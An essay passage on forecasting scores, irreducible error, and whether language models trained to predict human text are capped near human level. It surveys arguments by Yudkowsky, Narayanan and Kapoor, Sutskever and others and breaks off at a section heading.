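# The limits of predicting random human outputs, and what they imply for superhuman predictors

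## How predictions are scored, and why some errors cannot be removed

Some of what people produce is close to random. When you ask a stranger for a made-up word, a "random" digit or six lottery numbers, nobody, including the stranger, can confidently predict the answer. Ordinary writing also contains many such details, including typos, the surname of a minor character, and the choice between two equally good synonyms. This affects any system that predicts people, including language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. Even after such a system has used everything it can observe and compute, some randomness remains that no predictor can eliminate.

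People disagree about what the limits of predicting random human outputs imply for superhuman predictors. Some think a predictor of people can't get far beyond human level. Others think predicting text takes more ability than writing it, and still others think random outputs aren't worth a predictor's effort. They disagree partly about how random people are and partly about what words mean. "Error", "random" and "irreducible" have fairly exact meanings in forecasting theory, but it is easy to switch from one meaning to another without noticing.

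### Scoring a probability

Much of that theory comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system, announcing whatever would score well in place of what they expected. His remedy was to ask for probabilities and to penalise the squared distance from what happened. In the version now common for yes-or-no events, the Brier score of one forecast is $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who says 70% and sees rain scores 0.09; if the day stays dry, the score is 0.49. Lower is better, and one averages over many forecasts. (Brier himself summed the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so scores on his scale are twice as large.)

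The other standard penalty is log loss, which is the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. The penalty is 1 bit for an outcome the forecaster gave a one-in-two chance, 3 bits for a one-in-eight chance, and infinite for an outcome the forecaster called impossible. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and a logarithmic score, respectively.

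Why square the distance, when the plain distance looks simpler? Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.8. Under the plain distance, an honest forecaster who says 0.8 pays 0.32 on average, and one who claims certainty pays only 0.20. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, rejects the plain distance for this reason: it pays people to exaggerate. The squared version doesn't. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected Brier score is

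$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 \;=\; p(1-p)+(p-q)^2 .$$

The forecast doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. The same algebra works with a personal belief in place of the true probability, so a forecaster who doesn't know the true probability expects to score best by stating that belief. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would be "fooling nobody but himself", and he thought forecasters would learn this from experience.

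### The part of the score that nobody can remove

Log loss comes apart in the same way. Let $p(y)$ be the true probability of each outcome and $q(y)$ the forecast. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 p(y)$ gives

$$\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{q(y)} \;=\; \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)} \;+\; \sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The left side is the expected log loss. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the target, which is the loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that every proper score has its own entropy and divergence. For the Brier score, these are the $p(1-p)$ and $(p-q)^2$ terms above.

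A better predictor with the same information can reduce only the divergence. The numbers below, calculated from the two formulas, show how much room for improvement that leaves.

| True chance | Forecast | Brier floor | Expected Brier score | Log-loss floor (bits) | Expected log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
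| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.72 | infinite |

The best possible forecast for a fair coin, 50%, has an average log loss of 1 bit and a Brier score of 0.25. A child who says 50% does as well as the best forecaster in the world, and anyone who sees a pattern that isn't there and gives a different probability does worse on average. Someone who calls a single toss with total confidence may get a perfect score on it, but won't keep that up over many tosses. The event with a probability of 0.8 leaves a little room for skill. A forecaster who says 0.7 has an average Brier score of 0.17, while one who knows the exact probability scores 0.16.

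The table shows two reasons to be careful when comparing scores. First, scores on different sets of questions mix how predictable the questions are with how good the forecaster is, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) caution in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The perfect forecaster of coins gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.17 of the slightly careless forecaster of the 0.8 event. Second, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently. For the 0.8 event, the Brier score favors a forecaster who claims certainty (0.20) over one who says 50% (0.25), while log loss favors the one who says 50%, because claiming certainty has an infinite expected loss.

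### New information lowers the floor

The lowest error a predictor can achieve depends on both the target and what the predictor knows about it. Claude Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding work of information theory, defines the conditional entropy of $y$ given $x$ as the uncertainty that remains about $y$ once we know $x$, averaged over the values $x$ can take.

Suppose a man repeatedly calls out heads or tails, each equally often, but switches from his previous call 80% of the time. A predictor that can't hear his earlier calls can do no better than give each side a 50% chance, for an average loss of at least 1 bit per call. If it has heard the last call, it can give a switch an 80% chance, which lowers the minimum to 0.72 bits. A very simple program with access to the earlier calls will therefore do better on average than any predictor without it, however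 intelligent.

Shannon proved that knowing $x$ reduces the uncertainty of $y$ on average, unless the two are independent, in which case the uncertainty stays the same. A particular fact can still leave a forecaster less sure than before, as when clouds roll in on a day that had looked certain to stay dry. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, explains that the best forecast from given information is the conditional probability of the outcome given that information, and that any other forecast does worse under a strictly proper score. Bröcker also points out that a well-informed forecaster whose probabilities are off can score worse than a less informed one. All of this assumes a predictor that can work out whatever its information implies, which a real one with limited computing power often can't.

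Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define irreducible error as the expected error of the ideal prediction rule for a given set of observed features. They note that predicting direction with 55% accuracy would be a striking success for a stock, given only its past returns, but a dismal failure for the Earth, given the masses and positions of the sun and planets. The Earth score would mean that the rule was bad. For the stock, most of what matters lies outside the features, so a better rule would improve predictions only a little, while new data might improve them a lot.

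Outside textbook examples such as coin flips, analysts don't know the true probabilities, so they have to estimate the lowest achievable error. With enough data, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it by grouping cases that share the same features and finding the prediction that best fits each group. This works when each combination of features appears many times, but not for something like a paragraph of prose, which may never occur twice.

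### Irreducible for whom?

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty with another pair of terms. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, comes from randomness in the world, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the usual explanation that only the epistemic part can be reduced. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this with an unfamiliar coin. After a handful of flips, you don't know whether the coin is fair or slightly biased. A thousand flips would go a long way towards settling that, which would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but leave the next flip just as random.

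Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic can depend on what the predictor knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could call the toss better than chance, which would make the aleatoric uncertainty epistemic. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) treats dice the same way, but puts randomness that is built into a fundamental physical theory in a separate category. Human outputs are presumably mostly like the dice. A digit that someone says on impulse is noise to a predictor with only the transcript, but might be less noisy to one that knew the person's habits.

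More data of the same kind won't always help, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the training data contain no information about a hidden variable with two possible values. A learner could collect such data forever and remain a full bit uncertain about the variable. This uncertainty comes from ignorance, and a single observation from a different setting would remove it. Whether uncertainty is irreducible therefore depends on what the predictor may look at, so it helps that the definition of Fudenberg and colleagues names the features up front.

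"Error" can mean the predictor's error or a mistake made by the person being predicted. A person's mistakes can be systematic or random. A systematic mistake recurs under the same conditions. A writer who thinks "definitely" has an "a" in it will misspell it every time, and a predictor that has seen this twice can expect it a third time. A random mistake varies even when everything the predictor observes stays the same, as when a finger lands on the neighbouring key. Random mistakes raise the minimum error a predictor can achieve, but systematic ones do not, because the predictor can learn them. How many human mistakes are of each kind is an empirical question.

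### Predicting text, and imitating it

Language models are trained by next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure computes the log loss on the token that the author actually wrote, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that loss slightly lower, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) applies the decomposition to this process, splitting the loss per token into the entropy rate of the human source (roughly, the uncertainty that remains about each token given everything before it) and the divergence between human and machine. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy rate.

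A predictor of people might have to name each outcome, give probabilities, or generate a convincing record of outcomes, and arguments about its limits often confuse these tasks. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time. To name each outcome, the predictor should always say heads, which is right on 80% of tosses. To give probabilities, it should assign 0.8 to heads. To generate a convincing record, it should print heads at random with probability 0.8, because an unbroken run of heads would look fake. If that record is scored as a set of guesses about a real run of tosses, it matches only 68% of them on average ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), which is worse than always saying heads.

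A forecaster who gives probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Bröcker observes, however, that a forecaster can be calibrated by always quoting the long-run frequency, which tells you very little. Gneiting and Raftery therefore ask for forecasts as sharp (as concentrated on particular outcomes) as calibration allows. Kolassa works through 64 forecasts of events, 30 of which happened. Quoting the overall frequency every time would have given a Brier score of 0.249. Distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones improved the score by 0.061, imperfect calibration worsened it by 0.012, and the final score was 0.199.

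A model can produce text that sounds human over short stretches without predicting what anyone will write. Shannon generated mock English from the frequencies with which words follow one another. The result was gibberish, but it included the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which sounds like English for about ten words. Over longer stretches, imitation is more closely tied to log loss. Liu estimates that an ideal judge needs about $\ln 10/d$ tokens to reach 10-to-1 odds on whether a text came from the human or the machine, where $d$ is the divergence per token in natural-log units. At a divergence of 0.1 that is 23 tokens; at zero, the judge can never reach those odds. A model with zero divergence imitates human text perfectly, but its log loss still equals the full entropy of that text because it can't determine which word a particular person will choose next.

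The target and the available information fix the floor, but they don't settle how capable a predictor must be to reach it, or whether the target's difficulty or randomness limits the capability needed. For a fair coin, the floor is as high as it can be with two possible outcomes, and a child can reach it by saying 50%. For the positions of the planets, the floor is close to zero, and reaching it required astronomy.

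## The view that a predictor of people tops out near human level

Some people expect language models to end up about as capable as people because they learn from text that people wrote. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against this view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A commenter on the post recalled hearing it from skilled engineers at Google, who thought that even enormous neural networks would have to stop at human level because the internet is only human-level.

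Two different arguments can support a ceiling near human level. The first is that training rewards a model for resembling people, so it stops improving the model once the resemblance is complete. The second is that if an event is mostly random, skilled people may already predict it about as well as anything could. People probably conflate the two because both suggest that machines will level off near the best humans. But only the second argument depends on randomness. A chess player who always made the same move in the same position would be perfectly predictable, and a model that copied him would still play no better than he does.

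### A ceiling set by the teacher

Suppose that grandmasters who reach a certain chess position play a safe move 70% of the time, another reasonable move 25% of the time, and a hard-to-see winning move 5% of the time. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average log loss of 1.08 bits, the lowest possible. Suppose another model identifies the winning move, gives it a 90% probability, and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Its average loss is 4.11 bits. The second model would play this position better, but next-token training would push its probabilities back towards the human frequencies, because people usually miss the win. Once a model matches those frequencies, finding better moves doesn't lower its log loss.

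A commenter called titotal made this argument under Yudkowsky's post. titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game, excluding games by computers and games in which somebody cheated with a chess program. The model would focus on modeling the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-rated player, at his best. titotal granted that this would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but argued that the model would be learning to play human chess and that Stockfish, a program built to win, would crush it. titotal thought that even the 2023 version of Stockfish would beat such a model from the far future.

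The human-level ceiling applies to performance at the task the teacher was doing, not to how well the model predicts the teacher or how much it has to understand to do so. A perfect model of Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would play like Carlsen only because it chose its moves by predicting his. It would be far better than any human at predicting him, since presumably nobody alive can say how likely he is to play each move in any given position.

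A model learns from millions of people, and the forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* puts the limit at the wisdom of the crowd, the accuracy that people reach together when their individual mistakes cancel. If every player blunders in a different way, the most popular move will often be better than a typical player's move. Researchers have trained chess models that outplay everyone they learned from, as a later section describes. One commenter objected that only random mistakes cancel, and that bias might account for most of the error. In the position above, for example, a model that always picked the most popular move would never find the win.

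*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues for a teacher ceiling on a much larger scale. Silver and Sutton are both known for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities fairly well, but think that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks". They argue that existing human data can't contain new theorems and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people currently understand.

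A model may also learn the mistakes of the people it imitates. In Silver and Sutton's example, a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits inhabiting objects, one from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People got past each stage by testing their ideas against the world, and a model that only copied their reasoning could not have done that.

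The same limit can return after the imitation stage. Developers often ask people to judge a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers they rate highly. If the judges can't recognise a better strategy, the model gets no reward for finding it. Silver and Sutton call the usual result an "impenetrable ceiling". They prefer to reward outcomes. For example, a health assistant would be rewarded based on the user's resting heart rate and sleep instead of an expert's opinion of its advice.

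People who hold this view still think machines can surpass humans. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that were new to both games. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, started from about 100,000 proofs written by people. It then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a formal proving system, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. So the limit applies to training only on human text, and a system that starts with that text and then learns from results can exceed it. The argument also doesn't cover text whose content no writer chose, such as the prime factors of a large number or the results of an experiment, which the next section discusses.

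### Asking the model for a win

Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, responded to titotal's chess argument. Shlomi agreed that a model which predicts each event from its causes can't do better than the process that produced the events. But texts often give the outcome first. For example, a record of a chess game might name the winner before listing the moves. Shlomi argued that a good enough predictor trained on such records could play superhuman chess if its prompt began by saying that White wins.

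Probability theory shows how this would work. For any given position,

$$P(\text{move}\mid\text{White wins}) \;=\; P(\text{move})\times\frac{P(\text{White wins}\mid\text{move})}{P(\text{White wins})} .$$

The model still starts from how often people play each move, but it now gives more weight to moves that tend to lead to a win. If, in the earlier position, White goes on to win 40% of games after either ordinary move and 90% after the hard-to-see one, White wins 42.5% of games overall. Putting "White wins" at the top of the page raises the probability of the hard-to-see move from 5% to 10.6%. If both sides then play on as people usually do, White's chance of winning rises from 42.5% to 45.3%. The model is still only predicting, but it plays this position better than the average player in its training data. Training a model to match human text therefore doesn't strictly limit it to the level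 of the people who produced the text.

The improvement is small, however, because a chance of winning can't exceed 100%. The line about the result can multiply a move's probability by at most $1/P(\text{White wins})$, which is about 2.4 here, so the model will almost never play a move that people almost never play in a position like this. The gains add up over a game, and the multiplier can be much larger when White is losing, since a win from there would take exceptional play. But the model then needs accurate probabilities for rare moves, on which it has the least data. The win rates also come from games between people, so the model will favour traps that work on people and may not work on Stockfish.

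titotal replied the next day that a future GPT might indeed beat the best human by learning what a winning game looks like. It would still be matching patterns in human games, though, and Stockfish has no such limitation. titotal also pointed out that chess programs already beat the best players by a ridiculous margin, while GPT, with as much computation, was still making illegal moves. This is a weaker claim than the one titotal began with. Imitation could be a very inefficient way to become superhuman at chess even if it has no ceiling.

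### A ceiling set by the target

The argument for a target ceiling is that many of the things we most want to predict are more like a fair coin than like chess. Stockfish plays chess far better than the best humans, but no predictor can expect to do better than a human at guessing fair coin flips.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They think machines beat humans at chess mainly because humans are slow, and that few real-world tasks depend on fast calculation. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity [randomness] of the phenomenon", and they think "human performance is essentially near that limit".

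Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that stating these predictions precisely takes some care, because it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

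Even if the irreducible error is high, people may not be close to it. A score alone doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible and how much is the forecaster's own. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat irreducible error as a property of the phenomenon alone, whereas the floor defined earlier depends on what the predictor can observe. A system that reads far more than any human team may therefore have a lower floor than the team.

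Why would the limit fall near human level? The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, raises a version of this question in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay. The group is discussing how little data a machine might need to learn, and it sees no reason in advance to put any limit at the human level.

For forecasting, I think the coincidence is less suspicious than it sounds.

 

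When events are very random, getting close to the floor takes little skill. Being 10 percentage points off the true probability on every question adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, so a decent forecaster and a perfect one can have nearly the same average. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it also makes their claim depend heavily on what "meaningfully" means. A 10-point error in the chance of a war could matter a great deal to a government, even if it barely changes the average score. The allowance for calibration also matters, because if skilled people are already near the floor, poor calibration could account for much of the remaining gap.

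Daniel Reeves gives probably the best recent argument for a target ceiling in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). He and some coauthors once compared prediction markets, where the odds on bets serve as forecasts, with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and box-office revenue. The markets did only slightly better. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), puts their advantage over the simple models at 3% for sports and 6% for films, measured by the typical size of the error. Reeves concludes that most events people care about are chaotic, about as hard to predict as next month's weather, and that extra intelligence adds little once you know which team is better. He is talking about the next couple of years, and concedes that his argument may not hold for an actual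 superintelligence.

Alexander objects that sports leagues deliberately keep games uncertain, using salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams. By his calculation, the markets in the sports data score 0.04 Brier points better than a forecaster who always says 50%, while professional forecasters on Metaculus, where the questions are mostly geopolitical, score 0.13 points better. That is good evidence that geopolitics is more predictable than football. But it doesn't show how close the professionals are to the lowest achievable error, which is what the argument is about.

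### Telling the two ceilings apart

Both arguments imply a plateau near human level, so finding a plateau wouldn't show which argument is right. Comparing systems that learned in different ways helps to decide between them.

| Result | Does the teacher set the limit? | Does the target set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models that copy people level off, but systems that learn from results go far past them | Probably | No |
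| A model that has only copied people far outperforms the best of them | No | No |
| Systems with very different training all level off at about the same score | Probably not | Probably, unless they all lack the same information |

Chess programs that learn by playing themselves rule out a target ceiling near human level in chess, but they don't test titotal's argument, because they don't learn from people. A test of that argument would be to train a model only on human games and see how it plays against stronger opponents. For elections, one would check whether forecasts still improve with better training or more computation, and whether they improve with new information.

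Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting claim "a great test case" in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). He judged the best AI forecasters and the best people too close to tell apart in mid-2026, and expected a decisive answer within two years. He suggests that if the AI forecasters level off near human level, then maybe there is something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor will also be right about persuasion and research. If the AI forecasters keep improving, he thinks we should worry that AI will do the same in other skills.

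How far a plateau in forecasting would extend to other tasks depends on its cause. The AI forecasters that Alexander describes are usually models such as ChatGPT or Claude with added research tools, and these models learned much of what they know from human text. If learning from people were holding them back, the same problem might well appear in research, and training on the outcomes of past questions might fix it. If the events were too random, better training wouldn't help, and the plateau would be little evidence about AI's limits in research or persuasion. Reeves compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. No machine will ever be better than people at that game, but this is no reason to think that superintelligence won't be a big deal. He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, "just not forecasting in particular".

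## The view that predicting text demands more than writing it

Yudkowsky begins his post by asking readers to imagine being in a box, guessing the next word of every text on the internet. He thinks the difficulty of that job doesn't stop at human intelligence, or even at the intelligence of the smartest person who ever wrote anything online, because guessing a writer's next word can take abilities that the writer never needed.

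### Easy to write, hard to guess

His first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write such a line by picking the primes first and multiplying them, which takes a computer almost no time even when the primes have hundreds of digits. A predictor is given the product first and must factor it to predict the rest of the line, and nobody knows a fast way to factor large enough numbers.

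The product determines its factors, so the lowest achievable loss on them is zero bits. A predictor that can't factor the product has to spread its probability over all the primes that might fit. When each prime has a hundred digits, its loss on the first factor is roughly 320 bits. None of this loss comes from randomness, but a predictor would need superhuman factoring ability to remove it.

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) turn the example into a short proof. They assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient program can factor the product of two large random primes more than 1% of the time. An efficient program that picks the primes first can write these lines perfectly. But an efficient program that writes one token at a time, sampling each according to its probability given the text so far, will almost always get the factors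 wrong once the numbers are long enough.

The order in which text is read changes how much computation prediction takes, but not the text's total randomness. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) illustrates the constant total with the 81 products of two single-digit numbers, written like 3 × 4 = 12. Read forwards, each factor carries 3.2 bits and the product adds none. Read backwards, the product's digits carry much of the information. For a predictor that can do the arithmetic, the total is 6.3 bits either way. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found a mild asymmetry in real prose. Models trained on reversed text had a loss 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French than identical models trained on normal text.

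Yudkowsky's next list pairs hashes with the texts that produced them. A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure computes from a text, and recovering the text from the code is far harder than computing the code. Many texts share the same hash, so a perfect predictor would also have to judge which of the possible texts a person was most likely to have written. He contrasts such a predictor with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could fool the second by choosing any plausible text and computing its hash, whereas a next-token predictor has to work out the actual text from the hash it is given.

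One such list is enough to refute the idea that a predictor never needs more ability than the writer, but it is little evidence of what language models will learn. Yudkowsky himself says GPT obviously won't factor large numbers this way, and a model receives hardly any reward for getting partway to a factor.

### Working out who is writing

The same asymmetry appears in text that has nothing to do with cryptography. Let $x$ be the text so far and $y$ the next word. Let $z$ stand for everything that shapes the next word but isn't on the page, such as who the writer is, what they know and where the plot is going. The best forecast is then

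$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

A writer already has a particular $z$ and only has to produce one word from the corresponding distribution. A predictor has to infer from the text which values of $z$ are likely, work out which words each makes likely, and put as much probability as it can on the word that comes next.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery that is about to name the killer. To predict the name, a reader has to solve the crime from the clues. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the novelist may never have solved it, because a novelist can choose the killer first and then invent the clues.

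*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also reports an experiment in which a model learned to make an inference that the source of its data never made. A simple program generated sequences of 512 symbols using a table that gave the chance of each of eight symbols following any given symbol. The model received only part of the table, followed by the sequence. It could look up the probabilities in that part, but had to estimate the others from what had followed the same symbol earlier in the sequence. Its final loss matched the best achievable by combining the two methods, although the program had used only the table.

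In a harder experiment, the researchers hid some of the input to a simple rule that scrambles a row of ones and zeros, and trained a model to predict the output. The model got close to the lowest possible loss, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits. Training can therefore teach a model to infer things its source never had to infer, but some of these inferences quickly come to require too much computation.

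A predictor also has to infer a writer's mistakes. Suppose a pupil adds 47 and 38, forgets to carry the ten, and writes 75. To predict 75 from her and 85 from a classmate, you would normally need to know both how to add and how she goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to foresee your errors and reproduce them on stage, without being as error-prone as you are. He similarly argues that predicting how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't require a mind that works like flint.

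A model's mistakes therefore don't prove whether it could have done better. A model that writes 75 may be imitating the pupil, or it may be bad at addition. To find out, you would have to test whether it gives the correct answer when that is the likely continuation of the text.

Yudkowsky also points out that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish. Someone might take an hour to write a rap battle, whereas GPT-4 had to predict each word in a fixed number of steps, which he guessed at 200 "or however many layers it's got". A predictor that succeeded would do in a moment what took the writer an hour. But the limit on steps is also a reason to expect real models to fall short. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that models were quite good at multi-step reasoning when they could think out loud, but bad at it otherwise. Most finished prose leaves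 out the thinking behind it, so a model learning to predict it has little chance to do that thinking.

### "Mongo" in bits

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, somebody asks you to make up random words, and you say, "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a Mind that hears the first three words, perhaps also reads your entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability of coming next. He doesn't claim that GPTs can do this. He argues that such a Mind could also play you very convincingly, but that this wouldn't mean it was only as smart as you.

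Assigning the correct word a probability of 20% gives a loss of $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits. If, without any clues, the last word was equally likely to be any of 50,000 candidates, a predictor's loss would be 15.6 bits. To reduce its average loss to 2.3 bits, the Mind would need at least 13.3 bits of information about your choice from your earlier words and your history.

| Predictor | Average loss (bits) | Information needed about the choice (bits) |
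|---|---|---|
| Gives all 50,000 words the same probability | 15.6 | 0 |
| Gives its best guess 20%, is right a fifth of the time, and knows nothing about the other words | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| Gives the actual word 20% every time | 2.3 | 13.3 |

Being right one time in five takes far less information than giving the actual word a probability of 20% every time. Giving the actual word 20% once is not evidence of skill, because it can happen by luck. Someone who put 20% on an arbitrary word would have a loss of only 2.3 bits on the rare occasions when it came up, but 15.9 bits the rest of the time, which is worse than giving every word the same probability.

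The figure of 50,000 is only an illustration. If people effectively choose their made-up words from 1,000 candidates, the starting loss is 10 bits and the Mind needs only 7.6 bits of information. Either way, that information has to be in what the Mind observes. If you said "mongo" because of something that left no trace in your earlier words or your posts, no amount of intelligence would recover it. Yudkowsky stipulates that the Mind can give the word 20%, but he offers no evidence that such traces carry enough information about the words people invent. The example still shows how different the two tasks are, because you could say "mongo" without knowing why, while the Mind would need a very detailed model of you to give it 20% every time.

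### Predicting the world behind the text

Yudkowsky's best examples involving ordinary knowledge are news reports and the results sections of scientific papers. Researchers usually run an experiment because they don't know how it will turn out, then write down what happened. A predictor that has seen only the methods has to guess the result. Guessing correctly can take more intelligence than the writer has, because the writer observed the result and didn't have to predict it.

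In the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky proposed training a model on scientific papers up to 2010 and asking it to write papers from 2020, given only their titles and dates. A commenter objected that new papers report facts that can't be inferred from earlier ones, such as the properties of a newly discovered species of bacteria. Someone else brought up Darwin, who correctly inferred from an orchid's unusual shape that a moth with a long proboscis must exist. Another reply was that working out even some of the new findings would lower a model's loss.

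That last reply is enough for Yudkowsky's argument. But the bacterium example shows that a predictor could anticipate results far better than any scientist and still get much of a future paper wrong. The exchange doesn't settle how much of the paper anyone could deduce in advance, which is an empirical question.

Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with a short version of this argument, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. In NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), an account of his conversation with the company's chief executive, Sutskever describes what a network learns from text as a representation of the process that produced it, and "a projection of the world".

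Sutskever disagreed when Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance. He argued that predicting people well means understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind what they do. He thought a good enough model could then work out how a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would behave, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

This last step needs more support than the rest of his argument. Training on text checks a model's guesses about people who wrote something, but not its guesses about a genius who never existed. In a second interview with Patel, in 2025, Sutskever was also less impressed by how models extrapolate. He suggested that they generalise inadequately, which might help explain why they do better on tests than in real-world use.

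The pseudonymous writer janus had described the limit differently in *Simulators*, a 2022 post on what language models are. In janus's view, the most a model can learn from a set of records is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than the skill of the ablest contributor. The phrase means everything that the records together reveal about how one thing depends on another. Suppose one sailor's log records the tides and another's records the phases of the moon. A model that learned how the two are related could use one log to predict the other, even if neither sailor had noticed the connection.

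janus cites the Decision Transformer as evidence that a model can surpass the people or programs it learned from. The model learns to predict actions from records of past behaviour, and janus says it can match the best systems of its kind after training on random behaviour. Its input includes a target score, so giving it a high score works like giving a chess model the information that White wins. janus also cautions that extracting everything a dataset implies may not be easy.

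### What the argument establishes

In his post, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are being trained on a harder task than being an actual human. One reviewer objected that the task of being human isn't capped at human intelligence either, since smarter people are better at it, however it is defined. The reviewer accepted only the narrower claim that being an actual human isn't enough to do GPT's task. Another commenter thought the sentence meant that predicting text is harder than doing it only as well as a human does, which is true of practically any task, including chess. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

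Read that way, the claim is modest and clearly correct. Next-token training can keep rewarding a model for improving at prediction after it has passed every human. The ceiling described in the previous section limits how well a model plays or writes when it copies people, not how well it predicts them.

But a model may be unable to improve even when the loss rewards improvement. In the comments on *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, Yudkowsky wrote that any limits on a system's intelligence come from the trainer's limitations, not the loss. In practice, a developer has a finite model, finite data and a training method that may never find the best solution.

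Cao and Vempala's main theorem is that minimising next-token loss can produce a model whose next $k$ tokens cannot be distinguished from genuine text by any checking program below a given size. The gap between this theory and practice can be large, because the proof assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a model of its size and allows the model a running time that grows exponentially with $k$.

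The reviewer who preferred the narrower claim also thought that the limits of a model trained only on human text no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers were already adding synthetic data and training on human ratings. For the part of training that does consist of predicting human text, the practical question is which improvements a limited model will make first. Learning to predict "mongo" would take a great deal of computation to save a few bits. The next section discusses replies to Yudkowsky by the AI-safety researchers Jan Kulveit and Paul Christiano that are relevant to whether a model would ever learn to do it.

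## The view that random outputs are not worth predicting

Jan Kulveit agrees that a system learning to predict the internet needn't stop at human level, but in a reply posted within a day of Yudkowsky's essay, he disputes the reasoning behind that conclusion. A predictor with unlimited resources would learn everything there is to learn, but people and GPTs have limited resources. Kulveit says they face a problem of "cognitive economy", which is how to use limited computation to reduce prediction error as much as possible. Whether a system will ever learn to predict "mongo" then depends on how much computation that would take, and on what else the same computation could achieve.

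### Harder than being human?

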